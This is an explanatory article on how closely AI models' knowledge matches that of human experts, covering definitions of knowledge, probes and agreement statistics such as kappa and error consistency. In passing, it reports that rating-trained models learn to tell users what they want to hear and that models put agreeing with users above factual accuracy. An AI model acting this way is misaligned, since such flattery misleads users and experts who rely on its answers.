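# Human-AI knowledge alignment: what it means for a model's knowledge to match that of human experts, and how the match is measured

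## What it means for a model to know what experts know

Human-AI knowledge alignment is the degree to which an AI system's knowledge of a subject matches that of human experts. Most of the research concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. People can prompt them to answer questions, rate items or explain their answers.

Suppose a hospital runs such a model on the charts of a surgical ward. The model flags one patient as high-risk for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physician on duty, who has not seen the flag, reaches the same conclusion. They agree about this patient but may not know the same thing. The physician relied on the patient's falling blood pressure and confusion, while the model may have relied on the fact that someone ordered a blood test at three in the morning, which staff tend to do when they are already worried.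 On a ward where every patient gets that test at three, their judgments will diverge. The physician might also put the risk at 40 percent and the model at 95. The physician takes for granted that a septic patient has an infection, but the model, if queried separately about infection, might predict none. Over a year, the two could make the same number of mistakes but miss largely different patients.

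"Knowledge alignment" has no settled definition. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls a training example knowledge-aligned when the model already knows every claim in it, a definition that doesn't involve experts. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026), the aim is to repair the knowledge of a person who keeps failing at a task that an expert can do. Work closer to the sepsis case is called expert alignment, concept alignment, representational alignment or abstraction alignment.

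### Five definitions of knowledge

Engineers mostly use a simple test. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) count a model as having mastered a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence about it, such as one missing the name of the president of the United States in 2024. But the answer can change with the wording. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as Germany's capital under one phrasing and Hamburg under another, and they point out that the usual protocol gives full credit for a single correct answer. They therefore took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and worked out what each would require of a model.

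On the true-belief account, a model knows a claim if the claim is true and the model believes it. To believe it, the model must be more confident in the claim than in the alternatives, be confident in everything that follows from it, and hold no belief that contradicts it. The justified-true-belief account relaxes the requirement about consequences but adds one for justification, which can be a sound rationale from the model or training text to which researchers can trace the answer. The virtue account requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth, which rules out justified beliefs that are true only by luck. In the standard example, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and he is right only because there is one behind a bush, where he can't see it. To show that a model meets the virtue account's requirement, researchers would have to show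 that it recalled the answer from a source it treats as reliable and did not guess, and nobody has a dependable way to show that yet.

On the predictive account, which is the pragmatic one, a belief is knowledge if it usually leads to other correct beliefs on relevant matters. Finally, some philosophers hold that knowledge is basic and that no one can break it down into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues interpret this, rather loosely, as a store of known facts inside the model. They advise against using this definition because no one has found such a store and, on the least demanding reading, a model would know whatever it outputs.

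They tested the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the claim and added that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it answered no. Because of that contradiction, the model doesn't know the claim under the true-belief account. It does know it under the justified account, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation that included egg-laying mammals, and under the predictive account, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true. The true-belief account seems too strict here. Plenty of zoologists would give the same quick "no" in conversation, and no one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so a standard that required this would imply that physicians don't know much either.

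Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people to rate their agreement with the definitions from 1 to 5. About half were philosophers and 36 percent were computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
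| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Successful prediction | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes, while the computer scientists split 31 to 34. More computer scientists (55 percent) than philosophers (24 percent) said models could have knowledge in theory. The groups were small, roughly 53 and 38 people, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. The questionnaire also left out the requirement about logical consequences, so respondents judged a weaker version of true belief than the one the paper defines, and the word "useful" may have put people off the predictive account. Still, the two definitions that did best in both groups are the two that depend on how a belief came about, which comparing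 a model's answers with an expert's does not test.

### Where to look for a model's belief

Four of the five definitions depend on belief, but it is unclear what a model's beliefs are. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that models have beliefs: they know what the capital of France is, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But anyone who doubts that models have beliefs will also doubt that they know what the capital of France is. A better argument could come from three places.

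The most obvious evidence of what a model knows is the text it outputs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a behavioural criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that claim or text that fits with it. This criterion works for any model that researchers can query. But developers also train chat models on people's ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this training makes the models better at telling users what they want to hear.

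Researchers can also look at a model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of each word or fragment in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce that answer. Researchers can instead show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the word "True". Finally, they can examine the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an output. They do this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to tell from the internal state alone whether a statement is correct.

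In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use the same scale to measure knowledge in a model's probabilities and in its internal states. For each of about 1,700 questions, such as who made a vehicle or who is a person's spouse, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them against the reference answer. They added the reference answer if it had not come up, then paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. Under a given scoring method, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

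One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and by this measure it ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly. When the researchers asked it to verify answers, it got 5 of 8, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.98. The probe ranked all 8 correctly. The same model therefore knows the fact hardly at all, fairly well or perfectly, depending on where one looks. (Even the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465. It had the order right without being sure of anything.)

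Across three models, the probe scored on average 40 percent higher than the best probability-based method, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Because the method takes a lot of computation, all three models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in larger models is unknown.

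Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating the internal state a probe reads as a belief, each of which can be met to some degree. First, the readings should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right. Second, they should be coherent, changing appropriately when a sentence is rephrased or negated. Third, the same method of reading should work across subjects. Fourth, the model should use the state in working out what to output. Accuracy alone is not enough, because in their earlier experiments a probe that scored above 80 percent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about chance, once they added sentences containing "not". By the fourth condition, the most striking cases in *Inside-Out* are also the most doubtful, because the model never gives the right answer even though an internal state identifies it, which suggests that the model makes little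 use of that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein raise another problem. Training or testing a probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and for such statements "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting the model's record of expert opinion. Truth and expert opinion differ only where experts are wrong or divided, and researchers have no answer key for those cases.

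### Five levels and three kinds of expert

It therefore makes sense to compare the model with experts level by level, rather than ask only whether it knows what they know. The sepsis case has five levels. The first is answers, the labels that the model and the physician give each patient. Comparing these comes closest to the engineers' simple test. The second is errors, where the comparison is whether the two go wrong on the same patients. No definition of knowledge requires this, since an error isn't knowledge, but shared errors are a clue that the two work in a similar way.

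At the level of confidence, one compares how sure the model and the experts each are. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), for instance, draws on a card-game study with 703 participants in which researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence tracked the players' own. Those were ordinary players, but the same comparison works with experts. At the level of concepts, one compares how each party sorts the subject, such as whether it places septic shock close to sepsis and puts dehydration, which also speeds the pulse, somewhere else. People can use the same word but differ over what it covers. *Alignment Games* (2026) gives the example of a chair, whose height one might assume by default to be about 18 inches, though the default depends on the chairs one has encountered. Last, the reasons are the considerations that each party offers for its answer, and the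 justified-true-belief account belongs at this level. Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer is a separate problem.

Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. Two physicians can cite the same reasons but assign different labels because one is more cautious. A model can match a physician on every label while relying on the timestamp on the blood test instead of the physician's reasons.

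The expert reference is whatever stands in for expert knowledge in a comparison. It can be an individual, a panel, or a codified source. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) uses individuals, testing how well a model can predict the scores that each of nine experts gave to proposals. Pooling a panel's judgments reduces the effect of individual quirks, so the result may not match the judgment of any member. A codified source, such as a disease classification, is public and easy to check against, but it leaves out what clinicians know and never wrote down, so a model might do well against the classification and badly against the physicians who use it.

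### Agreement, truth and values

Experts can all be wrong about something, so a model that agrees with them can be wrong too. *Are language models rational?* takes truth to be the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective whoever holds it. A measure of agreement does not apply that standard. It gives a model full marks for sharing the experts' mistake and takes marks away when the model is right and the experts are wrong. *Stick to What You Know* distinguishes real-world knowledge from what a model takes to be the case, which may include false beliefs. What the experts believe is a third thing, separate from both.

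Agreement can also be the wrong thing to reward in training. *AssertBench* (2025) reports that models tend to prioritize agreeing with the user over factual accuracy. If the user is an expert with a misconception, this tendency raises the measured match with expert opinion but makes the answer worse.

Values are distinct from knowledge, but they are easy to overlook because ordinary labels can reflect both. Suppose two physicians both put a patient's chance of sepsis at 15 percent. One calls that high-risk because they dread missing a case, while the other doesn't because they worry about prescribing needless antibiotics. They disagree about the label even though they agree on the facts. So when a model and a physician disagree about whether a patient is "high-risk", the cause may be a gap in the model's knowledge or a different view of which mistake is worse.

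### Do shared concepts have to come before shared values?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both talk about "motion", but the first is explaining changes of quality and the second the paths of projectiles, so they would struggle to agree even on which questions are worth asking. A young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a wide glass and a narrow one will think the taller column holds more, so the child and the adult will struggle to agree on a fair split.

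Even when a model and an expert use the same words, they may mean different things by them. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does will fit all three. By the same reasoning, a model that uses "sepsis" as physicians do might mean something else by it. Quine's argument applies equally between humans. Rane and colleagues accept this and aim only for talking with an AI system to work as well as talking with another person.

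The juice example gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people must share concepts before they can share a value. A child and an adult may both want equal shares, so they already have the value in common. They can't agree on which split is equal because the child lacks the concept of volume. The example shows only that people need shared concepts to apply a value together.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises the argument using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version infers which reward would explain observed behaviour. For each candidate set of preferences, the observer works out how likely a person with those preferences would be to act as this person did, and favours the candidates that make the behaviour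 likely. The standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct understanding of the world.

Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. But the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. The observer can avoid this mistake by inferring what Alice wants together with how she sees the city (her "construal" of it).

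The paper's upper limit on the size of the mistake is γ·R/(1−γ)² times the mismatch between the real map and the person's map. R is the largest reward available in a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The factor γ/(1−γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, but the actual mistake can be much smaller than the limit. Mistaking an open door for a wall counts as a mismatch of 2, the maximum, which puts the limit at 180 times R when γ is 0.9. Yet at that γ, no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times R. Rane and colleagues call their limit tight, but that can hold only for mismatches much smaller than the one in their own example.

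The simulations are stronger evidence. Rane and colleagues built three small mazes with blocks, some of which had passable notches that a walker might overlook. When a simulated walker ignored the notches and so could reach its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes, the standard method inferred with confidence that it preferred the other goal. The method that also inferred the walker's construal identified the correct goal. They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hard case, 70 percent named the walker's true preference, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three easier cases. The human judgments matched the joint method more closely than the standard one (correlations of 0.97 and 0.76, each based on four data points). However, the instructions had told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. The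 study indicates that people can reason this way after a hint, but it is poor evidence that they do so unprompted.

Much of the argument holds. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires some idea of how that person sees the situation. Someone who watches a physician withhold antibiotics can't tell whether she is guarding against resistance or has overlooked a test result, and a system that always assumes the former will draw the wrong conclusions about what physicians want.

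The title goes further than that, however. The observer who interprets Alice correctly does not share her map, since he knows that the door is open and that she doesn't know it is. The result supports modelling people's concepts, which is compatible with having better ones. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* takes this approach, inferring what a learner is missing relative to an expert in order to supply it. It is also a stretch to say that Alice lacks a concept, because she knows what an unlocked building is and has a false belief about this one. The experiments use reward as a stand-in for values, but the reward is a preference for one goal over another. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns against moving from general preferences to talk of human values unless the researchers justify it.

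The word "prerequisite" is the hardest to defend. The method that succeeded inferred concepts and values together from the same paths, rather than settling the concepts first. It could do so only because the preferred goal was plainly reachable in one of the mazes. Values often help determine what a concept covers. *Alignment Games* describes collaborators who differ over what is "good enough" because one cares about speed of production and another about durability, and notes that such commitments usually go unspoken. The meaning of "high-risk" also depends on values, so a hospital that wants a model to use the term as its physicians do will have to tell the model how bad those physicians think a missed case is.

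## Agreement in answers and the limit set by disagreement among experts

The simplest way to compare a model with an expert is to count how often they give the same answer. Suppose both read the same 100 charts and label each one positive or negative for some disease. Each labels 90 charts positive, and their labels match on 84 of the 100.

| | Expert: positive | Expert: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
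| Model: positive | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Model: negative | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 84 percent can be largely due to chance, because two readers who each say "positive" nine times out of ten will agree on most charts even if neither has looked at them.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of charts and both negative on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so chance agreement is 0.82. The observed agreement of 0.84 is only 0.02 higher, and the most it could have been higher is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

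κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It is low here because almost all the agreement is on the common label. Of the ten charts that the expert called negative, the model also called two negative, and chance alone would have given one. A model that called every chart positive would have a kappa of 0, even though it would agree with the expert on 90 percent of the charts, more than the 84 percent here.

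Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the expert and the model had each split the charts evenly and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. This makes it hard to compare kappas from two hospitals with very different rates of disease. Kappa also falls when two readers use a label at different rates. If the expert labels 90 charts positive and the model labels 70, they can agree on at most 80 charts, and kappa cannot exceed 0.41 even if both would rank the charts identically by risk. The only difference may be how much risk each requires for a positive label, which is partly a question of values.

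### Ordered scales and larger panels

Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (1 − 0.16/0.18 in the example). Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, which suits categories with no order, such as pneumonia, asthma and heart failure. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, however, 1 against 3 is a worse mismatch than 1 against 2. Weighted kappa accounts for this by multiplying each disagreement by a weight before taking the ratio. The weight is usually the square of the distance between the two ratings, so 1 against 3 counts four times as much as 1 against 2.

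Both versions compare two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it estimates the latter from everyone's pooled labels. It handles any number of raters, ordered or unordered labels, and items that some raters skipped. For the 100 charts, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa.

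Skipped items are common because experts' time is expensive. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three medical professionals score 59 answers from a chatbot for pregnant women in India, but only 18 received scores from all three. Fleiss' kappa, another measure for panels, requires the same number of ratings for every item, so using it for all three experts would have meant discarding the other 41 answers. The researchers instead computed weighted kappa for each pair of experts on the answers both had scored, then averaged the results, giving more weight to pairs with more answers in common.

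### The human ceiling

Jha and colleagues also had a language model score the answers. On correctness, its weighted kappa with the experts was 0.31, compared with 0.45 among the experts themselves. The agreement among experts is the human ceiling, and the model's kappa means little without it.

| Criterion | Model with experts | Experts with one another | Range across pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
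| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Communication | 0.045 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Fit with local language and culture | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 |

The model's score on communication was close to zero, but the experts hardly agreed about communication either, so there was little shared opinion for it to match. On local fit, its score was near the limit set by the experts' disagreement. On correctness, its score was lower than the agreement between even the two experts who agreed least. These numbers are rough, since one pair of experts had only eight answers in common on local fit. The comparison also somewhat favours the model, because its scores were compared with the experts' average, which is steadier than any one expert's scores, while the experts were compared with one another individually.

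The same scores looked better when the researchers measured distance. On correctness, the model differed from the experts' average by 0.29 points on average, and each expert differed from the others by 0.27. But the experts' scores clustered near 1, the best mark, with an average of 1.32, so a judge that gave every answer a 1 would have been off by about 0.32. Unlike average distance, weighted kappa corrects for the agreement that this clustering produces.

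A model and experts can also disagree because they rely on different references. An early version of the model judge agreed with the experts only 68.3 percent of the time, partly because it marked advice based on India-specific guidelines as wrong. It also penalized "I don't know" and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. Agreement improved once the researchers gave it the guideline passages and told it to check answers against them.

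On some tasks the ceiling is very high. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the researchers and a model each sorted 100 records of a model's reasoning on maths problems by whether it had mostly tried to solve the problem or had concluded that the problem couldn't be solved. The two researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.96, and the model agreed with each of them at 0.94. A kappa of 0.45 would have been poor on this task, but it would have put the model level with the experts in judging whether the pregnancy answers were correct.

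The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can score above it. Suppose each of several experts is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them will agree on 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that is always right will agree with each of them on 80 percent. A score above the ceiling can therefore mean that the model is better than the individual experts. It can also mean that the model has learned a mistake most of them make.

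### The alternative annotator test

Even when the ceiling is known, someone has to decide whether a model is close enough to replace an expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for that decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators (people who label the items), and they suggest using 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three physicians, Ahmed, Brown and Chen, and a model all label the same 100 charts. The test then goes as follows.

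1. Leave Ahmed out. For each chart, work out what share of the remaining physicians agree with Ahmed and what share agree with the model. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores.)
2. Count how often each does at least as well as the other, with ties counting for both. Say they tie on 80 charts, Ahmed is closer to Brown and Chen on 12, and the model is closer on 8. The model does at least as well as Ahmed on 88 percent of charts, and Ahmed does at least as well as the model on 92 percent.
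3. Subtract a margin from Ahmed's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and his co-authors use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model "wins" against Ahmed if its 0.88 is significantly higher than 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72. A paired t-test on the chart-by-chart differences gives t = −3.6, which is a clear win.
4. Do the same for Brown and Chen. Since each extra test is another chance of a fluke, apply a correction that limits the expected share of false wins to 5 percent.
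5. Compute the winning rate, the share of physicians against whom the model wins. If it is at least 0.5, the test supports using the model in place of a human annotator.

The standard for a "win" is generous here, since the model won even though Ahmed was closer to his colleagues more often than the model was. With a margin of 0.1, t would be −1.3 and the model would not have won. The margin is largest for experts because their time costs the most, but a wrong label may also do the most harm on tasks that need experts. A hospital would therefore have good reason to choose a smaller margin or require a higher winning rate.

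Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results for photographs of skin lesions show that a yes-or-no test is useful because it can show a difference between models that their correlations don't make clear. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the human annotators, and it passed by winning against all six of them. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.67, and it failed, winning against none.

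The outcome also varied within a task. On the lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found that judgments of research ideas were similarly uneven. It tested 14 models against more than 6,000 comparisons made by active researchers, and the models diverged from the researchers especially on whether an idea was feasible. A model that passes on a task as a whole may therefore be unfit for the part that matters most.

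To compare models, Calderon and his co-authors average the figure from step 2 (88 percent in Ahmed's case) over all the annotators. Ties count in the model's favour, so this average is easy to misread. On a task that compared two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o did at least as well as an average expert 77 percent of the time, yet it didn't win against any of the three experts.

The paper also proves that, for labels, a model gets a perfect average if it always gives the majority's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Because the model is compared with the annotators, a careless or dishonest researcher could make it look good by recruiting poor ones. The paper therefore recommends always reporting how well the annotators agreed with one another.

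### Testing without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test examines each person separately, so each must label a fair number of the same items as the others. Many projects don't meet this condition, for example because a large pool of people label a few items each, or because the dataset doesn't record who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the older test's requirements. Their AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels on each item, no matter who gave them.

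The test compares agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, within two panels of labels. A program draws a random sample of items from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each item. These labels form the first panel, and the second is a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three. The program computes alpha for both panels and repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times. The model passes if, in about 95 percent of the runs, swapping in its labels doesn't lower alpha by more than a set margin.

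The default margin is 10 percent of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If the humans' alpha is 0.6, the mixed panel's alpha may be up to 0.04 lower, and if it is 0.9, only 0.01 lower. The test is therefore stricter where people agree more. This seems better than basing the margin on what the annotators cost.

Omar and her co-authors tested 18 models. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. The task mattered more than the model. All 11 models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the humans' alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

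One of the datasets, small photographs of animals and vehicles, came with correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing meant that a model was accurate. Human annotators were right 94 percent of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but naming what is in a photograph is very different from most expert work.

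Passing the test means much less when the humans barely agree. If their labels are close to random, replacing one of them with another random label changes nothing. In simulations, a model that guessed at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass while matching part of the panel poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed, and the other three all failed with the Latinx annotators. The same problem could occur with a panel of physicians from several specialties.

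Omar and her co-authors also warn that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. If all three physicians learned the same outdated rule and the model picked it up from the same textbooks, its labels will match theirs and it will pass. A model that follows the correct rule will disagree with all three physicians on the charts where the rule matters, which lowers the mixed panel's agreement and could make the model fail. When Omar and her co-authors simulated a bias common to the humans and the model, models that made more random errors than the humans still failed, but a researcher could not have detected the bias from the test result. Detecting it requires an answer key from outside the panel, as does measuring error consistency.

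### Same order, different scores

When experts give scores instead of labels, a model can agree with them about which items are better and disagree about how good any of them are. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. It is 1 if both sides rank the items identically, whatever scores they gave. Lin's concordance correlation also takes account of the scores themselves:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

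If an expert rates three items 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 4, 5 and 6, the rank correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.25, because the difference between the means increases the denominator of the concordance formula.

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in a study of advice for rice farmers, *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the advice from an analysis of what affected yields in 28 Japanese fields, then revised it ten times, running new analyses each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. They received the versions in random order and weren't told which was which.

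The models gave higher scores than the crop scientists on every criterion, by 1.42 points for relevance to the local context and up to 2.27 for clarity. Concordance was low, between 0.04 and 0.38. But the two groups ranked the versions similarly, with rank correlations from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. The crop scientists' average score peaked at the third revision and the models' at the fourth.

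The models' average is therefore reliable enough for picking the best version, but not for deciding whether the advice is good enough to send out. If the rule were to send any version that averages 5 or more, the crop scientists' scores would rule out every version, since their highest average was 4.91. The models' scores would allow even the last version, which averaged 5.18 from the models and 2.64 from the crop scientists.

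The rankings were similar only up to a point. The crop scientists rated the last version lower than the first (2.64 against 3.68), while the models rated it higher (5.18 against 4.78). With only 11 versions, the correlations are uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for the clarity criterion runs from −0.28 to 0.79. The model figures are also averages over many models, which varied a great deal individually. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared each model's favourite version with the crop scientists' on the seven criteria and the overall average. Gemini 3.0 Pro's favourite was within one revision of the crop scientists' on seven of these eight measures. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, came that close on only one.

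Both groups gave the later versions higher marks for considering costs, although the data contained nothing about costs. The criterion covered only whether the advice addressed costs, so the agreement doesn't show whether the economics was sound.

Models also gave inflated scores in *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), a study of hints for students working on logic problems. Two expert graders, who agreed closely with each other, gave the hints an average of 1.66 out of 4 for explaining how a step serves a smaller goal within the proof, while a model using the same scoring guide gave 2.47. The model's scores for clarity and consistency were close to the experts', so subtracting a fixed amount from all its scores would not have fixed the mismatch.

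When researchers compare items, they often check only whether the model and the experts rank them in the same order. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) relies mainly on rank correlation because its analyses compare responses with one another. It reports a correlation of 0.707 between a model's scores and those of eight people with experience of tutoring maths. Agreement on the overall winner is weaker evidence of alignment than agreement on the order of the items. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators and models preferred the same tutor on all four measures, but their scores correlated only weakly.

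A model can also have the opposite fault, giving scores close to the experts' while ranking the items badly. Calderon and his co-authors had six models rate summaries. Scores from Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the lowest correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.12, but the highest average on the researchers' comparison measure, at 0.62. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, at 0.54, but averaged 0.48 on that measure. The researchers attribute this partly to lopsided scores. If experts give most summaries the same mark, a model can stay close to them by giving that mark too, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

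### Comparing open-ended answers

Many expert answers are free text rather than labels or scores. Suppose three teachers comment on a student's essay. The first writes three warm sentences suggesting more evidence, the second writes only "Evidence?", and the third writes three warm sentences about commas. The first two comments make the same point, but the first and third are more alike in length and tone.

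*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of ideas with an odd-one-out task. An expert reads three comments on the same piece of work and picks the one that differs most in a specified respect, such as what it tells the student to change. Nam and her co-authors chose this format because people find it easier to compare texts than to put a number on how similar two texts are. They combine the choices of several experts into probabilities, so a comment picked by four out of five experts gets 0.8.

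Ten maths educators made 640 of these judgments on comments about students' reasoning in lesson transcripts, and seven English teachers made 458 on essay feedback. Teachers had written some of the comments, and language models had written the rest. The researchers then tested how well 36 automatic measures could predict the experts' choices. Some measures counted shared words, some compared the texts' topics, and some used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The rest were language models that did the odd-one-out task themselves.

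Most of the measures failed to match the experts, and differences in style and length skewed their results. The language models did best, 11 to 18 percent better than the other methods, but they agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Nam and colleagues recommend using language models to reduce how much experts have to review, with the experts still making the final judgment.

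The size of the language models' lead may be partly due to how the researchers scored the other measures. Those measures only give the similarity between two texts, so the researchers had to convert similarities into probabilities. They set each comment's probability of being the odd one out to 1 minus the share of the total similarity that came from pairs including it. Suppose an embedding gives the two comments about evidence a similarity of 0.8, and gives the comma comment a similarity of 0.6 with each of them. The comma comment is correctly ranked as the odd one out, but its probability is only 0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others.

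Nam and her co-authors score predictions by Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. If every expert picked the comma comment, the embedding's distance would be 0.61, hardly better than the 0.65 for guessing, while a language model that picked it every time would score 0. Language models also did worse when they rated the similarity of pairs instead of picking the odd one out. That could be because of the conversion, or because comparisons are easier than ratings for models, as they are for people.

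## Agreement in errors and in what is found difficult

Suppose two trainee doctors take an exam of 100 questions and each gets 80 right. One misses 20 questions about drug doses, and the other misses 20 about reading X-rays. They have the same score but know different things, and only a question-by-question comparison of their mistakes shows this.

If a model and an expert both get nearly every item right, they will agree on nearly every item, however differently they work. Most of the evidence about how they differ is in the items that at least one of them gets wrong.

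### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa computed on whether two systems are right or wrong on the same items, instead of on their answers. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, the agreement to expect by chance is:

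expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is again (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). For the two trainees, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa depends on how many of their 20 errors they share.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
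| 4 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

If they share 12 errors, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The trainees in the example share none, so their kappa is −0.08 / 0.32 = −0.25, the lowest value possible when both are right 80 percent of the time.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result if its results on the remaining items were independent. With a kappa of 0.5, the second trainee copies the first on 50 questions, which reproduces 10 errors. Chance adds two more shared errors on the other 50, for a total of 12.

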